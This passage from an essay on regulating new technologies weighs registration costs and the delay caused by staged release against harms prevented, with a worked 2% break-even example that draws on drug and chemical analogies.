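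Casper and colleagues also call the cost of registration practically negligible, but they don't estimate it. That is plausible for one form but less obvious for all 15 rules together, particularly for a small developer. They respond to the fear that paperwork will lead to stricter rules by pointing out that this would happen only if somebody found the information persuasive.

Slower release has a more serious cost, because it also delays the benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. False alarms, like the one over saccharin, add to the cost. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, and releasing it in stages delays full use by one year. Suppose also that, if it has a hidden harm, the stages would prevent 50,000 deaths. The delay saves lives on balance if the chance of such a harm is above

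1,000 / 50,000 = 2%

Nobody knows that chance for a new product, and we can't work it out from the historical cases. The other two numbers are easier to estimate. Patients lose little if an acne cream arrives late, so Utah can go slowly, whereas people die every week that a cure for a fatal disease is delayed. The number of deaths that a slow release might prevent depends on how fast use would otherwise grow and how long the product's effects would last. Chemists can often measure persistence before anyone knows of a danger. For something that spreads quickly and stays in the environment for a century, even a chance well below 2% could justify the wait.
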